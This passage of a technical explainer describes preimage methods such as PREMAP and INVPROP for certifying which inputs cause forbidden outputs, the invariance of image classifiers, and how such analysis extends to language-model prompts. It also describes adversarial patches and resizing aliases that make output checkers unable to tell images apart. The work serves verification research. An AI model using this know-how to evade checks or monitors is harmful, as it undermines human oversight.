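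The choice of split matters. Cutting the square in half at x1 = 0.5 also narrows the ranges of the neurons, but less effectively.

| Split | Region that must contain all triggering inputs | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 ≤ s ≤ 1.73 | 64% |
| at x1 = 0.5 | s ≥ 1.2 in the left half, 1.1 ≤ s ≤ 1.7 in the right half | 32.5% |
| at s = 1 | 1.4 ≤ s ≤ 1.6 | 10% |

The under-approximation needs more splits. Without a split, the lower bound on f is α(s − 1) − s/2, which is never above 0 in the square, so it identifies no triggering inputs. The bounds still identify none after the split at s = 1. A second split at s = 1.5 fixes the state of the second neuron, and the bounds then produce the two strips that the exact method found.

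### What each approximation is worth for safety

Every input outside an over-approximation of the forbidden preimage is safe, and proving this doesn't require listing any triggering inputs. Before the split, the loose band from 0.8 to 1.73 covers 64 percent of the square, so the other 36 percent is proven safe. An operator could refuse every input inside the band and be certain that no forbidden command gets through, but this would also refuse harmless inputs, which make up 54 of those 64 percentage points.

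An over-approximation can also prove that the preimage is empty. If the forbidden set is "0.8 or more", the unsplit bounds require s to be at least 1.6 and at most 1.47, which is impossible. If it is "0.6 or more", the unsplit bounds leave the band from s = 1.2 to s = 1.6, although no input gives such an output. Inputs inside an over-approximation may therefore be false alarms. Splitting at s = 1 proves that this preimage is empty too, because the conditions become s ≥ 1.6 and s ≤ 1.4.

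Every input inside an under-approximation provably triggers a forbidden output. This can show that a fault is real and help estimate its minimum size, but inputs outside it may also trigger one. For the network g, with its extra spike, the band from 1.4 to 1.6 would be a valid under-approximation even though it leaves out the second forbidden band near s = 0.55. Blocking only the inputs in the first band would still let those in the second through.

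These roles reverse when the calculation starts from the allowed outputs. Every input in an under-approximation of the *allowed* preimage is proved safe, so the triggering inputs all lie outside it. Many of the experiments below do this, with "the correct label" as the output set, so their under-approximations provide the safety guarantees.

### How PREMAP refines its answer

PREMAP begins with the whole input domain as a single region and then repeats four steps:

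1. It picks the region where the approximation and the true preimage differ most in volume, using random inputs to estimate both volumes.
2. It splits that region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by separating the inputs that turn a chosen neuron on from those that leave it off.
3. It recomputes the linear bounds in each part and adjusts the slopes α to make an under-approximation as large, or an over-approximation as small, as it can.
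4. It replaces the old polytope with the two new ones and checks whether it has reached the target volume or the limit on the number of rounds.

The regions never overlap and always cover the whole domain, so the approximation is valid after every round, though stopping early leaves it looser. PREMAP keeps only one line per inequality in each region, so on the toy network it would need the second split, at s = 1.5, to get the exact band.

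The toy network also shows why choosing a split is difficult. The under-approximation is still empty after the first split, so its volume does not measure progress. When PREMAP splits on inputs, it scores each cut by how close the sampled inputs come to satisfying the inequalities, even if none does yet. Compared with using volume alone, this reduced the number of polytopes by 44 percent and the running time by 51 percent on average for under-approximations of three controllers.

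Splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them, because a smaller input box can settle whether several neurons are active at once. In one pole-balancing task, input splits needed three polytopes, while neuron splits needed 106. Images have too many inputs, so PREMAP splits on neurons instead. Each split removes the chosen neuron's approximation error, and extra variables called Lagrange multipliers carry the new condition into the other bounds.

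Zhang and colleagues tested input splitting on small networks. For the first two tasks below, under-approximations had to cover at least 90 percent of the preimage's estimated volume, and over-approximations could be at most 110 percent of it. For the other three, the limits were 75 and 125 percent.

| Task | ReLUs | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 20 | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s |
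| Climb or descend | 21 | 15 polytopes, 10.8 s | 1 polytope, 1.0 s |
| Pole balancing | 128 | 66 polytopes, 31 s | 22 polytopes, 11 s |
| Moon landing | 128 | 97 polytopes, 76 s | 90 polytopes, 72 s |
| Formation flight | 512 | 677 polytopes, 590 s | 43 polytopes, 42 s |

The exact method took 3,175 seconds on the parking task. Over-approximations usually take less computation than under-approximations because the borders of each region already help to enclose the preimage, whereas an under-approximation has to fit inside it.

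Higher targets take much more computation on the larger controllers. When Marzari and colleagues ran PREMAP on formation flight with a target of 90 percent, it reached only 78.7 percent, with 1,002 polytopes after 656 seconds. RF-ProVe reached the target in a tenth of the time, but unlike PREMAP's polytopes, its boxes may contain some inputs outside the preimage.

### INVPROP: using the forbidden output to tighten the bounds

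INVPROP, the method in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, was designed only for over-approximations. Because an enclosure has to be correct only for triggering inputs, INVPROP can ignore every input it has already ruled out when it computes the ranges l and u. The narrower ranges give tighter lines, which rule out more inputs.

On the toy network, this reaches the exact band without any splitting:

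| Round | Range of s at the start | Range of s at the end | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.8 to 1.73 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.8 to 1.73 | 1.31 to 1.62 | 17% |
| 3 | 1.31 to 1.62 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 10% |

In the second round the first ReLU receives numbers from −0.2 to 0.73 instead of −1 to 1, so its upper line fits much better. By the third round s is always above 1, so the first neuron is always on and needs no approximation.

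The same shortcut is why INVPROP does not directly give under-approximations. Its ranges hold only for triggering inputs, so its lower bound may be too high for a harmless input and can't prove that an input is triggering. A later version instead encloses the preimage of the opposite condition and takes the inputs outside that enclosure as the under-approximation.

Without splitting, INVPROP's enclosure is also convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. It therefore fits poorly when the triggering inputs form separate groups. For the network g, any convex enclosure must include everything from s = 0.54 to s = 1.6, which is 77 percent of the square. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* reports the same difficulty with a network that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, where the familiar inputs formed two clusters. A single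 enclosure had 4.39 times the volume of the true set, and dividing the input domain into four parts reduced this to 1.14 times.

The gains are largest when errors would otherwise build up over many steps. In one experiment, INVPROP was used to enclose the states, each a position and a velocity, from which a machine would end up in an obstacle up to ten steps later. For the tenth step, the calculation treats ten copies of the controller and the machine's motion as one network with 21 layers. INVPROP's enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, compared with 4,021 times for the earlier method ReBreach-LP, and took 18 seconds to compute instead of 43. If the equations describe the machine correctly, a machine that starts outside the enclosure for a given step cannot be in the obstacle at that step.

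However, repeated tightening takes more computation, which grows with the square of the number of layers if INVPROP refines every layer. Zhang and colleagues compared the later version of INVPROP with PREMAP on a formation-flight task. After 361 seconds, INVPROP's enclosure was 1.88 times the size of the preimage, while PREMAP's reached 1.23 times in 9 seconds. They attribute the difference to PREMAP's choice of regions and cuts, and suggest combining the two methods.

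INVPROP can help with much larger networks if the only question is whether triggering inputs exist near a given image. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* added it to the verifier α,β-CROWN and tested an object detector with 167,000 neurons. Of the 116 cases the verifier could not settle immediately, it proved 48 without INVPROP and 54 with it, with a limit of five minutes per case. To save time, the combined method used the output condition only for the last two intermediate layers.

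### What is proved and what is estimated

PREMAP's linear bounds guarantee that every input in an under-approximating polytope gives the stated output, but they generally don't guarantee the reported coverage percentages. The claim that the polytopes cover 75 percent of the preimage depends on the preimage's volume, which is unknown, so PREMAP estimates it from random inputs.

The difference matters most when the reported coverage is 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues examined an image of a handwritten digit in which every pixel could change by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN could not determine within its 300-second limit whether the label always stayed correct. In 3 seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes of correctly labeled images that covered 100 percent of the region, up to sampling error. A thin sliver outside the polytopes could still contain a wrongly labeled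 image, so this result does not prove that the label always stays correct. As with ε-ProVe's boxes, sampling can show that any such sliver is probably small, but cannot rule one out.

The polytopes do not overlap, so the sum of their volumes is a minimum size for the preimage. Zhang and colleagues used this to check that a collision-avoidance network advises "clear of conflict" in at least 90 percent of a set of situations where two aircraft are moving apart vertically. Their polytopes covered 90.8 percent of the set in 5.6 seconds. Such a minimum is proven if the volumes are calculated exactly, and estimated if they come from sampling. An over-approximation gives a maximum size in the same way.

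### PREMAP2 and patches on traffic signs

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP for networks with many inputs. PREMAP splits on the neuron that divides its random inputs most evenly, whereas PREMAP2 favours neurons whose straight lines add the most error to the final bounds. After a split, PREMAP2 also narrows the ranges of neurons in both earlier and later layers. It draws new random inputs when a region has too few left, and it skips the slow optimization of the bounds where the samples suggest it would achieve nothing.

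PREMAP2 improves greatly on the original even on small controllers when both versions have to split on neurons. For pole balancing, the original covered 27 percent of the preimage in ten minutes, while PREMAP2 covered 78 percent in 21 seconds. For formation flight, the original covered nothing in ten minutes, and PREMAP2 covered 47 percent, short of the 75 percent target.

The main test concerned stickers, graffiti or patches of light on traffic signs. In each 32 × 32 colour image, a rectangle of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours. The fully connected network had 900 ReLUs in three layers, and the convolutional network had about 33,700, including 28,800 in its first layer. Björklund and colleagues gave each run ten minutes on one graphics card and counted it as complete if the under-approximation covered 90 percent of the patch patterns that left the predicted label unchanged.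 The "harder cases" exclude those that finished without splitting.

| Network | Cases | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all | 50% | 85% |
| Fully connected | harder | 32% | 79% |
| Convolutional | all | 36% | 70% |
| Convolutional | harder | 30% | 68% |

ProbSpec, another tool, splits only on inputs and completed 5 percent or less of the harder cases on either network.

A completed run does not prove that a sign is safe from patch attacks, because up to a tenth of the harmless patterns may remain undecided, along with every harmful one. The guarantee covers most patterns, which is reassuring if patches are random, but an attacker needs only one harmful pattern. To rule out an attack, the under-approximation would have to cover every possible pattern.

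The over-approximations in this experiment had a higher completion rate, 94 percent for both networks, but many provide little information. Most random patches do not change the label, so the set of all patches is often less than 110 percent of the size of the set of harmless ones. The method can then meet its target by returning the whole domain, without excluding any patches.

PREMAP2 also gives confidence intervals for its volume estimates. With 2,000 random inputs per region, the 90 percent intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most tasks. Users can give some inputs more weight than others, for example to favour patches that are no brighter than the rest of a dark photograph. The weights change the estimated volumes but don't affect the proof for each polytope.

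### Where the bounds stop helping

**Input dimension.** Halving the range of each of d inputs once creates 2ᵈ boxes, which is 256 for eight inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Splitting on neurons avoids these boxes, but the volume to be covered still grows extremely fast as the permitted change per pixel rises. Raising it from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume by about 3 × 10⁵². For a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, PREMAP needed two polytopes at 0.06 to cover an estimated 100 percent of the correctly labeled images. At 0.07 it needed 40 to cover three quarters of them, and at 0.09 it needed 563.

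**Undecided neurons.** The total number of neurons matters less than how many can still switch on or off within the region. In the convolutional network for traffic signs, each first-layer neuron takes input from a window of 3 × 3 pixels, so a 6 × 6 patch can affect at most 2,048 of the 28,800 neurons in that layer. The others have fixed inputs and need no approximation. Splitting decides the undecided neurons, but if PREMAP has to decide all of them this way, the number of cases grows as quickly as in the exact method.

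The position of a patch can matter more than its size. On the digit classifier, a single polytope covered an estimated 100 percent of the harmless patterns for a 3 × 3 patch in the centre of the image. For a 4 × 4 patch there, 678 polytopes covered 43 percent after 514 seconds. In the corner, seven polytopes covered 86 percent for a 7 × 7 patch, but 954 covered 21 percent for an 8 × 7 patch. Zhang and colleagues suspect that central pixels influence the output more and so leave more neurons undecided.

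**Loose bounds in deep networks.** The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where it is too high by −ul/(u − l). This error is 0.5 if z ranges from −1 to 1, and 5 if z ranges from −10 to 10. Errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which makes the lines there less accurate. After enough layers, the lower bound may be so low that the under-approximation is empty, as it was for the toy network before the second split. Empty under-approximations delayed PREMAP2 when Björklund and colleagues simulated a triangular sunbeam on a stop sign. It ran for some time before it could certify any patterns, then progressed quickly, and slowed again as the regions became small.

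Tightening the ranges inside the network reduces these errors but takes time. In PREMAP2 the overall gain was small, especially for convolutional networks, and Björklund and colleagues suggest turning the tightening off for larger ones. They leave transformers, the networks behind language models, to future work.

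## Image classifiers: very different images with the same output

The linear bounds in the previous section cover images close to a given image, such as variants of a digit whose pixels can each change slightly. Other images much further away produce the same output, and many of them look nothing like the first.

### Counting the free directions

A typical image classifier takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, turns this list into one score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

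For a tiny change to the image, each score changes almost linearly, so keeping one score fixed gives one linear equation in the changes to the image's 150,528 numbers. Keeping every score fixed gives 1,000 equations, so the image can still change in at least 149,528 independent directions. More generally, a fibre of a smooth function with d inputs and m outputs is *regular* if the m equations are independent at every point on it, and a regular fibre has dimension d − m. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a single output. The toy network has two inputs and one output, which is why the fibre of 0.45 consists of line segments.

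If the output is a list of probabilities, the input has at least one more free direction, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so the last one follows from the others. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (2026) calls the free directions "noise directions". Moving a handwritten digit along them makes the image noisier, but the classifier still gives the original class a high probability.

ReLU networks can also have flat regions, where the fibre has more than d − m dimensions. The toy network returns 0 on the whole triangle s ≤ 1 because both neurons are off there, so that fibre has two dimensions instead of one. The same happens in a large network wherever so many neurons are off that the 1,000 equations are no longer independent.

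The free directions differ from one image to the next. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one can move from a photograph before the linear approximation fails. It tested seven image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In random directions, the approximation was typically off by more than 10 percent after a change of 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels per pixel, depending on the encoder, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Fibres therefore bend, and staying on one requires repeatedly recalculating the direction.

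One can also count images directly, without assuming that the network is smooth, because image files store only whole grey levels. Each of the 150,528 numbers has 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has about 362,500 digits. If each score is a 32-bit number, the number of possible score lists has fewer than 10,000 digits, so the average number of images per score list has more than 350,000 digits.

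### When a shared output is a fault

Classification is meant to be many-to-one. A photograph of a goose should keep its label if the goose moves to the left or the light fades, and a classifier with small fibres would be useless. A fibre is a fault only where it contains inputs that the task requires the classifier to distinguish. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a change to an image a *nuisance* change if people would still give the image the same label, and a *semantic* change if they would not. Excessive invariance means that a semantic change leaves the output unchanged.

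The dimension count does not show whether images with the same output can differ in content, because all 149,528 directions might be changes of lighting, pose and background. To test this, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that they could run backwards. It converts the d numbers of an image into d other numbers by an injective map, so no information is lost. The first 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest are not used for classification. They combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a new image with exactly the first image's scores.

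The new image looked like the second image, object included. If the scores held everything relevant to the class, it would have shown the first image's object. Almost any content could go with any list of 1,000 scores. The network was a reasonable classifier for its time, with an error rate of 29.5 percent on ImageNet, compared with 30.4 percent for ResNet-18 and 24.7 percent for ResNet-50. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in ResNet-152. That network cannot run backwards, so they adjusted an image step by step until its scores approximately matched those of another.

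Jacobsen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the correct answer didn't depend on people's judgments of what an image shows. The inputs were points in 100 dimensions on one of two spheres, with radii of 1 and 10, and the network had to classify each point by its sphere. It reached 100 percent accuracy. Yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer, along a path that random test points would practically never reveal.

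Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using more evidence than it needs to do so. To demonstrate this, they added one pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the class. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images, but misread 73.8 percent of test digits without the extra pixel. Tests on images with the pixel could not have exposed this, because the pixel and the digit always agree in those images. The researchers then changed the training of their invertible network to remove information about the class from the unused numbers. This reduced its error rate on digits without the pixel from 57.1 to 34.7 percent, which is still high.

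### From a goose to a terrier

Balasubramanian and colleagues developed a way to follow a fibre in ordinary networks. The method starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves step by step towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step it removes the part of the move that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and adds a small correction in case the confidence has dropped. It stops if the confidence falls too far.

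The experiment used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources, with five targets for each. For a normally trained ResNet-50, the final images differed from the targets by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two grey levels per pixel. To a person they looked like the target photographs, but the network still gave them the source's label with high confidence.

Each of these final images is also an *adversarial example*, a photograph with a tiny alteration that makes the network put it in the wrong class. Jacobsen and colleagues had already pointed out that the same image can illustrate both problems. The altered terrier shows that the network is too sensitive when compared with the original photograph, and too invariant when compared with the goose. The new finding was that the goose and the altered terrier are connected by a straight line along which the average confidence in the source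 class was 0.96. Standard adversarial attacks do not produce such connections. When Balasubramanian and colleagues altered 1,000 images by a standard method and drew a line from each to a genuine member of its new class, the confidence fell to nearly zero along the line.

The linear pieces of a ReLU network help explain how a straight line can stay at high confidence for so long. For an image of d numbers, d − 1 independent directions leave a given score unchanged within one piece. If a line crosses n pieces, typically d − n independent directions leave the score unchanged in all of them. For an image of 150,528 numbers and a line through 100 pieces, that is 150,428 directions.

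These walks hold only one class's confidence roughly constant, so the images along them do not share exactly the same 1,000 scores. Jacobsen and colleagues matched every score exactly, but in a specially built network.

### Training against small changes

The usual defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, which alters training images to fool the network and trains it to give the original labels anyway. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this can make the network less sensitive to changes that should alter its output. The defence assumes that no change below a certain size affects the correct label. If that limit is too large, it allows changes that turn one digit into another, and the network learns to ignore them.

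Researchers tested this on handwritten digits. A program searched for small changes that would make a digit look like a different one, and one of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the program's images and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

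For 87 percent of the standard test digits, one of the networks they tested gave the correct label and was mathematically proven to keep it under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images, this network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with the people only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade images it agreed with them 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the same label even for some images whose correct label had changed. The polytopes that PREMAP certifies may also contain such images, though the changes to each pixel in the PREMAP experiments were often much smaller.

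A network can be this invariant and still do well on the test set, because the test set contains only tidy, centred digits. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 among these digits, and that changes of 0.4 barely affect this number. Counting bright pixels would be a poor way to recognise an 8 in general. It is also hard to choose a better measure of the size of a change. A measure that always ranked images with the same label as closer than images with different labels would itself solve the classification task, since one could copy the label of the nearest known example.

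Balasubramanian and colleagues found a similar effect in ResNet-50, but not in DeiT-S, a transformer for images. They measured each model's confidence in the source class at points along the lines described above and across triangles with corners at the source image and two of the final images.

| Network | Training | Source image | Lines | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
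| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | ordinary | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S | adversarial | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

### Model metamers

All of these experiments steer an image towards a chosen class. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues instead started from random noise and adjusted it until the activations at one layer of a network matched those of a natural photograph. They called the result a *model metamer*, after the term for physically different colours that look identical to people. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of two random photographs match each other, and if the network gave it the photograph's label.

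Two groups, of 22 and 21 people, then sorted metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resemble the original photographs. Their accuracy fell almost to the chance level of about 6 percent for the last layers, where many of the metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two networks for recognising spoken words.

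Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, so much of the invariance is specific to one network and the task does not require it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this with metamers that match several networks at once, made by switching between the networks every few steps. These were easier to recognise than the metamers of a single network.

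Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in Feather and colleagues' experiments, though never fully so. This is consistent with the findings of Tramèr and colleagues, who studied the final label under limited changes rather than the activations inside the network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports another limit to the benefit of adversarial training. It describes a search for images that change a network's representation at a chosen layer as much as possible while keeping a later unit's response the same. When the search targeted deep layers, people found the images for adversarially trained networks much harder to classify, whereas the trend was the opposite for standard networks.

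Feather and colleagues' method does not sample a fibre evenly, so it does not show what share of the fibre looks like noise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how widely such images spread. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90 percent. They calculated the images' *participation ratio*, which is 1 if the images vary along a single line and 150,528 if they vary equally in every direction. The ratio was over 130,000 for images made with a standard ResNet-50, and about 20 for natural photographs of one class.

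This figure is not the dimension of a fibre. The set of all images above a confidence threshold always has the full 150,528 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction keeps an image above the threshold. One would also expect a high participation ratio if the random starting images needed little adjustment. That would still be a problem, because confident "geese" would then lie close to almost any noise. Among 18 networks for smaller images (3,072 numbers each), the more robust ones had lower ratios, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250, compared with 3,060 for a standard network and 10 for natural images.

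Whether it is a fault for a classifier to give noise the same output as a real image depends on the task. An ImageNet classifier has no label for "none of these", so it must assign noise to one of its classes, and Tramèr and colleagues exclude images that people cannot label from their definition of a failure. Giving noise a confidence above 90 percent is harder to excuse if someone relies on confidence to filter out meaningless inputs.

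### What a checker of outputs cannot recover

Suppose a checker raises alarms based only on a classifier's 1,000 scores. All images in one fibre have the same scores, so they all get the same verdict, or the same chance of an alarm if the checker uses randomness. A tester therefore cannot work out from the verdict which image produced it, or even whether the image showed a goose or a terrier.

*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this exactly for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Software often shrinks an image before the model receives it. If it did so by averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels, the values 120 and 80 would give the same result as 100 and 100. When bicubic resizing, a common and more elaborate method, halves an image's size, it can remove a pattern that adds 1, −3, 3 and −1, or any multiple of these,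 to four neighbouring columns of pixels. The researchers used such patterns to draw marks that vanish completely when the image is shrunk. In one pair of images, the first contains three marks and the second contains two, but the model receives identical numbers for both.

They made 45 such pairs for three models and verified that the processed images in each pair were identical. None of 147 control pairs passed the same check. In the 18 pairs where they could compare the model's scores for the two images, the difference was exactly zero.

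If a proposed answer is right for one image of such a pair and wrong for the other, any checker that works from the processed image is right half the time on average. Asking the model to look again or reason for longer cannot help. If a tenth of the pairs in a test are of this kind, no such checker can exceed 95 percent accuracy. No one knows how often such losses cause errors on natural images. Cakiroglu and colleagues had to resize 200 benchmark images to suitable dimensions before making the pairs, and only eight of the pairs had clearly legible marks. The method also fails for some resizing ratios and for models that receive images at full resolution.

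A forbidden set also cannot separate correct from incorrect uses of the same output. In the toy network, a command of 0.4 or more was bad regardless of the sensor readings. But the label "goose" is wrong only for images that do not show a goose, so forbidding it would also reject every correct use of the label. A tester therefore has to compare each label with its image, and can do so only for the images in the test.

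A second classifier may help, because it gives the same output for different sets of images. Other networks usually fail to recognise a standard ResNet-50's late-layer metamers, so the two classifiers would disagree on many of these images. But a second model that receives the same shrunken image could not distinguish the pairs that Cakiroglu and colleagues made, because shrinking removes the difference before either model runs.

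## Language models: where the layer-by-layer computation stops

An image classifier outputs a single label, whereas a language model generates its answer one *token* at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token of the prompt and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* mixes information from different positions in the text, and a small ordinary network then processes each position separately. Networks with this design are called transformers. The vector that a layer computes at one position is the *hidden state* at that position. From the last layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Under *greedy decoding*, the model always picks the token with the highest score as the next token.

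One could find the prompts that lead to a forbidden answer by working backward from the scores, as with ReLU networks, but only the first step is easy.

### From scores to hidden states

Write h for the final hidden state and uᵢ for the output vector of token i, which holds the weights that produce its score. The score is uᵢ·h, the sum of the products of matching entries. Token i is the greedy choice when no other token j scores higher:

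(uᵢ − uⱼ)·h ≥ 0 for every j

These inequalities are linear, so the hidden states that lead to token i form a polyhedron. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, h1 and h2, and the vocabulary consists of "yes", "no" and "fire", with output vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). If "fire" is forbidden, the two inequalities are 3·h1 + h2 ≤ 0 and h1 + 3·h2 ≤ 0, which together define a wedge in the plane. The hidden state (−1, 0.2) lies inside the wedge, and its scores are −2 for "yes", 0.4 for "no" and 0.8 for "fire". The hidden state (−1, 1) lies outside it, and "no" scores highest.

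A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 99,999 inequalities per region, which is still manageable. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) drew a flat slice through these regions for Qwen-2, a model with half a billion weights. The final hidden state for "The quick brown fox" lies in the region of "jumps", and the one for "https://" lies in the region of "www".

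### Attention multiplies two unknowns

The next backward step has to undo a whole layer. The exact method can handle the layer's residual connections but not its attention. It can handle the small network at each position if that network uses ReLUs, but many language models use smooth activation functions instead.

For each position, attention computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the product of one position's query and the other's key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and attention uses these weights to average the values. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies queries by keys, which are both unknown because they depend on the prompt.

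On the same unit square, with x1 as the query and x2 as the key, the inputs with a score of at least 0.5 satisfy x1·x2 ≥ 0.5. This region has a curved edge, so no finite list of polytopes fills it exactly, but linear bounds can still enclose it. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses two planes that are never below the product and two that are never above it. On the unit square, the upper bounds are x1 and x2, and the lower bounds are 0 and x1 + x2 − 1.

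| Set | Condition | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Under-approximation | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | 12.5% |
| True set | x1·x2 ≥ 0.5 | 15.3% |
| Over-approximation | x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5 | 25% |

Splitting the square would narrow the gap but never close it, because each smaller piece of the surface is still curved. Splitting a ReLU at its bend leaves two straight pieces. The error also grows faster with the width of the ranges than it does for ReLUs. At the middle of the range, each plane is off by a quarter of the product of the two widths. Widening the query and key ranges from between −1 and 1 to between −10 and 10 therefore raises the error from 1 to 100, while the error of a ReLU's upper line grows only tenfold.

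Keeping both planes for every product would make the number of bounds grow exponentially through the network. Liu and colleagues therefore blend the two planes into one and adjust the blend to get the tightest final bound.

Softmax causes further trouble because each attention weight depends on all the scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. Suppose a verifier knows only a range for each of K scores and needs the lowest possible value of a weighted sum of the attention weights. The paper proves that the minimum occurs with each score at the top or bottom of its range, and that only K + 1 of the 2ᴷ combinations need checking. For 49 tokens, this leaves 50 combinations out of about 560 trillion. But the calculation treats the scores as independent when they all come from the same input, so the worst combination may be one that no input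 produces.

Most transformers also normalise their hidden states, in part by dividing each one by a measure of its own spread. The result is again a ratio of quantities that both depend on the prompt. The models that Liu and colleagues verified leave out this division.

### Most points are not prompts

Even a perfect backward calculation would end with a region of embedding space, and almost none of that space corresponds to text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, which are isolated points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. Meyer and colleagues distinguish *hard prompts*, made of real tokens, from *soft prompts*, which can be any lists of numbers.

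If no soft prompt in a region triggers a forbidden output, no hard prompt there does either. The reverse does not hold, because a soft prompt that triggers the output may not correspond to any text. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with one word at 0, another at 1 and none between, and everything from 0.3 to 0.7 triggered the forbidden output. The preimage would be an interval containing no words. Someone who had computed such a region would still have to search it for hard prompts.

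The same gap makes positive results less useful. A verifier may prove that a model's answer stays the same when a word's embedding moves a short distance in any direction. As Liu and colleagues point out, the proven region may contain few meaningful words, so the proof may provide little information about the effect of replacing the word with a synonym.

### An answer of n tokens needs n conditions

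The wedge for "fire" concerns a single token. To produce a longer answer, the model appends each chosen token to the text and runs again. Meyer and colleagues write the set of prompts that lead to a given answer of n tokens as n conditions on the same prompt:

1. After the prompt, the first token of the answer has the highest score.
2. After the prompt and the first token, the second token has the highest score.
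3. The pattern continues until the n-th token has the highest score after the prompt and the other n − 1 tokens.

Each condition involves a separate run of the whole network on a longer text, and the prompts that satisfy every condition form the preimage of one exact answer. A forbidden set usually contains a huge number of answers, because the same instructions can be worded in many ways. Its preimage is the union of the preimages of all those answers.

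If the answer can be of any length, there may be no general method for determining whether a model ever produces a forbidden token. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that transformers that generate intermediate steps can carry out any computation a computer program can. A method that always worked for these models would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Real systems limit the length of both prompts and answers, so this result doesn't apply to them, but the remaining finite problem is still very large.

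### Sampling requires a threshold

Many systems choose the next token at random, using probabilities that softmax computes from the scores. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A forbidden sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, still has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. If a prompt counted as triggering whenever a forbidden answer was possible, nearly every prompt would count, except in systems that cut off unlikely tokens.

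In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) therefore define q(p) as the total probability of forbidden answers after prompt p, and ask whether any prompt has q(p) above a chosen threshold τ. The preimage depends on τ. A prompt that leads to forbidden answers 30 percent of the time belongs to the preimage for τ = 0.1 but not for τ = 0.5.

Greedy decoding can miss prompts that often produce forbidden answers under sampling. If one exact answer has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding would produce it. Meyer and colleagues conclude that an answer no prompt can produce greedily never has a probability above 50 percent under sampling. This limit does not apply to the combined probability of several answers. For a given prompt, the greedy answer could be a harmless refusal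 while sixty forbidden wordings each have a probability of 1 percent, so sampling would produce a forbidden answer 60 percent of the time.

Under greedy decoding, running the model once shows whether a given prompt is a triggering input. With sampling, even checking one prompt requires adding up the probabilities of a vast number of possible answers.

### A judge in place of a formula

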